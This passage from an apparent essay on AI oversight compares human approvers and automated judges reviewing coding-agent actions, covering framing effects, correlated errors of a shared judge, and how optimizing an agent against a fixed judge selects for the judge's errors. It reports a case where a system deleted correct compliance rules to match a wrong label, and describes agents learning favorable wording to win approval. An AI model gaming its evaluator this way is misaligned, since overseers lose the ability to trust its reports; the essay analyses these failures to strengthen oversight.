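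The testers also added little as a second check. They blocked 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the two rates would have been about the same. The commands the classifier missed may have been harder to recognize as dangerous.

This study measured whether people notice a dangerous command during routine work. It did not test how they react to different descriptions of the same method, because nobody reworded the commands. Testers who approved a command without reading it could not have been swayed by its wording. The results also don't show how often the testers or the automated judge would have blocked a harmless command, since every command was dangerous.

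The setting may have made the testers less careful. They knew they were in a study and worked in a test environment, so a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the gap is large, and a principal who spends the day approving requests may face the same problem.

Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

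### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. If a plan and a series of commands lead to the same result, the difference could be a framing effect, because a plan presents the method as still open, while a permission request presents the next step of work already under way.

Several other explanations are at least as likely:

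- A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them.
- Rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a revision before the agent has done any work.
- Plans appear less often than permission requests, so users may read them with more attention.
- Most permission requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval.

The two percentages also describe different methods and possibly different users. To isolate framing, an evaluator would have to randomly present the same methods as either plans or requests. For example, half the principals could read a plan to move the 40 tests, and the other half a request to run the command that moves them, with the same facts in both. Both groups would also have to have received the same number of earlier requests.

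### Flips and net shift

Suppose a group of people and an automated judge each read 100 cases, once in plain wording and once in favorable wording. Calling the judge "steadier" can mean that it changes fewer verdicts between the two readings, or that its verdicts shift less in one direction. A judge can do better than people on one of these measures and worse on the other.

| | Rejection to approval | Approval to rejection | Flips | Net shift |
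|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 9 | 24 | 6 toward approval |
| Judge | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 toward approval |

The judge changes half as many verdicts as people do, but favorable wording raises its approval rate twice as much. For example, if both approved 60 of the plain descriptions, people would approve 66 of the favorable ones and the judge would approve 72. An agent that always described its work favorably would therefore gain more from the judge than from people.

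Many of the people's flips may have nothing to do with wording. Suppose 14 of their verdicts would change on identical text, close to the rate that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, and only 2 of the judge's would. Subtracting these leaves about 10 flips for each. By that measure, wording affects the people and the judge equally, although the judge's net shift is still twice as large.

The net shift is also easier to establish for the judge than for the people. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least as uneven as the people's 15 to 9 would occur about 31% of the time, so the people in this example may not actually favor approval. A split as uneven as the judge's 12 to 0 would occur about once in 2,000 tests.

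Most studies of people don't provide the data for such a table, because each participant reads only one version. The difference between the two groups gives the net shift but not the number of flips. To count flips, the same people have to read both versions, preferably at least a week apart and mixed with other cases, so they are less likely to remember their earlier answers. They should also read some cases twice in the same wording, to measure how often their answers change even when the wording doesn't.

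Which figure matters more depends on how the verdicts are used. A developer whose method gets a different verdict each week will care about flips in either direction, while an organization that wants to know how many unacceptable methods will pass has more reason to care about the net shift.

### One judge used everywhere

One reviewer's bias affects only the cases that reviewer sees, but a bias in a widely used judge affects every team that uses it. Suppose agents at 50 companies adopt the same unacceptable method and describe it in nearly the same favorable words. If each company has its own reviewer, and each reviewer independently has a 12% chance of approving the method, six companies will approve it on average, and it is practically impossible that all 50 will.

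Now suppose all 50 companies use the same judge, which wrongly approves 12% of such methods. The average is still six false approvals per method, but the companies now all wrongly approve the same 12% and get the right verdict on the rest. No company can discover a mistake by noticing that another reached a different verdict.

Human reviewers are not fully independent either. McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of wording, which means that it tends to push people in the same direction. But people differ in experience and in what they know about a project, so at least some of them may notice what others miss. Using several models provides only part of this variety, because judges from different companies often make the same errors.

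Once someone finds a shared judge's bias, it is easier to correct than the biases of many human reviewers. The evaluator can change the instructions or the threshold once, test the change and apply it to every later case. Correcting 50 reviewers would mean measuring each one's bias separately, and the correction might wear off as they got tired.

### Optimizing an agent against a fixed judge

The descriptions start to depend on the judge if developers use its verdicts to improve the agent, for example by training the agent on approved work or by letting it revise a description until the judge accepts it. The process then selects whatever the judge scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake.

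A simple model shows how this happens. Each attempt gets a score:

score = quality + error

Suppose an attempt's quality and the judge's error are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. The expected error on a single random attempt is zero. But if the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 10 attempts, the judge will overrate the winner by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. With 100 attempts, the same judge will overrate the winner by about 1.8.

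In this model, the winner's real quality rises by the same amount, so the search is still useful. The result is worse if certain wordings produce very large errors. Once the search finds such a wording, repeating it can raise the score more than improving the work would. Selection has this effect even if the agent doesn't understand the judge or intend to deceive anyone.

Judging the winner again helps only with random errors, so an automated judge's low random variation can become a weakness during optimization. The search can learn to exploit a stable error. Wong and colleagues found that their simulated judges with random errors held up comparatively well.

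Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports the same problem from several months of running systems in which one model rewrote instructions to raise the score another model gave. The systems mostly reviewed contracts and checked compliance with policies. Wahi concludes that the search selected instructions that exploited the evaluator's errors, so the errors did not average out. Errors in the reference labels had a similar effect. In one case, a wrong label led the system to delete correct compliance rules so that its answers would match the label.

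Rewriting the judge's scoring guide brought only limited improvement. Wahi instead recommends treating the judge's verdict as advice and relying on mechanical checks for the final decision, so that the judge's approval can never override a failed check. The system also keeps some test cases hidden from the models that propose changes. This field report used small test sets and one family of models, so it shows that these failures occur but not how common they are.

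For the test suite, a program could count the tests that ran each night and check whether the payment tests were among them. The way the change is described can't affect those results. The judge or a person still has to decide whether the team would accept the change, but the program can prevent the judge from approving a method because of a false belief about which tests ran.

The labeled cases also need updating as the agent adapts to the judge. The evaluator can have people judge a sample of the agent's recent work, using plain descriptions that someone other than the agent wrote from the record. If the judge's approval rate keeps rising while the people's stays the same, the agent is probably getting better at satisfying the judge rather than the principal.

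An agent trained on human approval can exploit human reviewers in the same way, by learning what persuades them. But an automated judge can score thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to read a few, and a trick that works on it once will keep working unless someone changes the judge.
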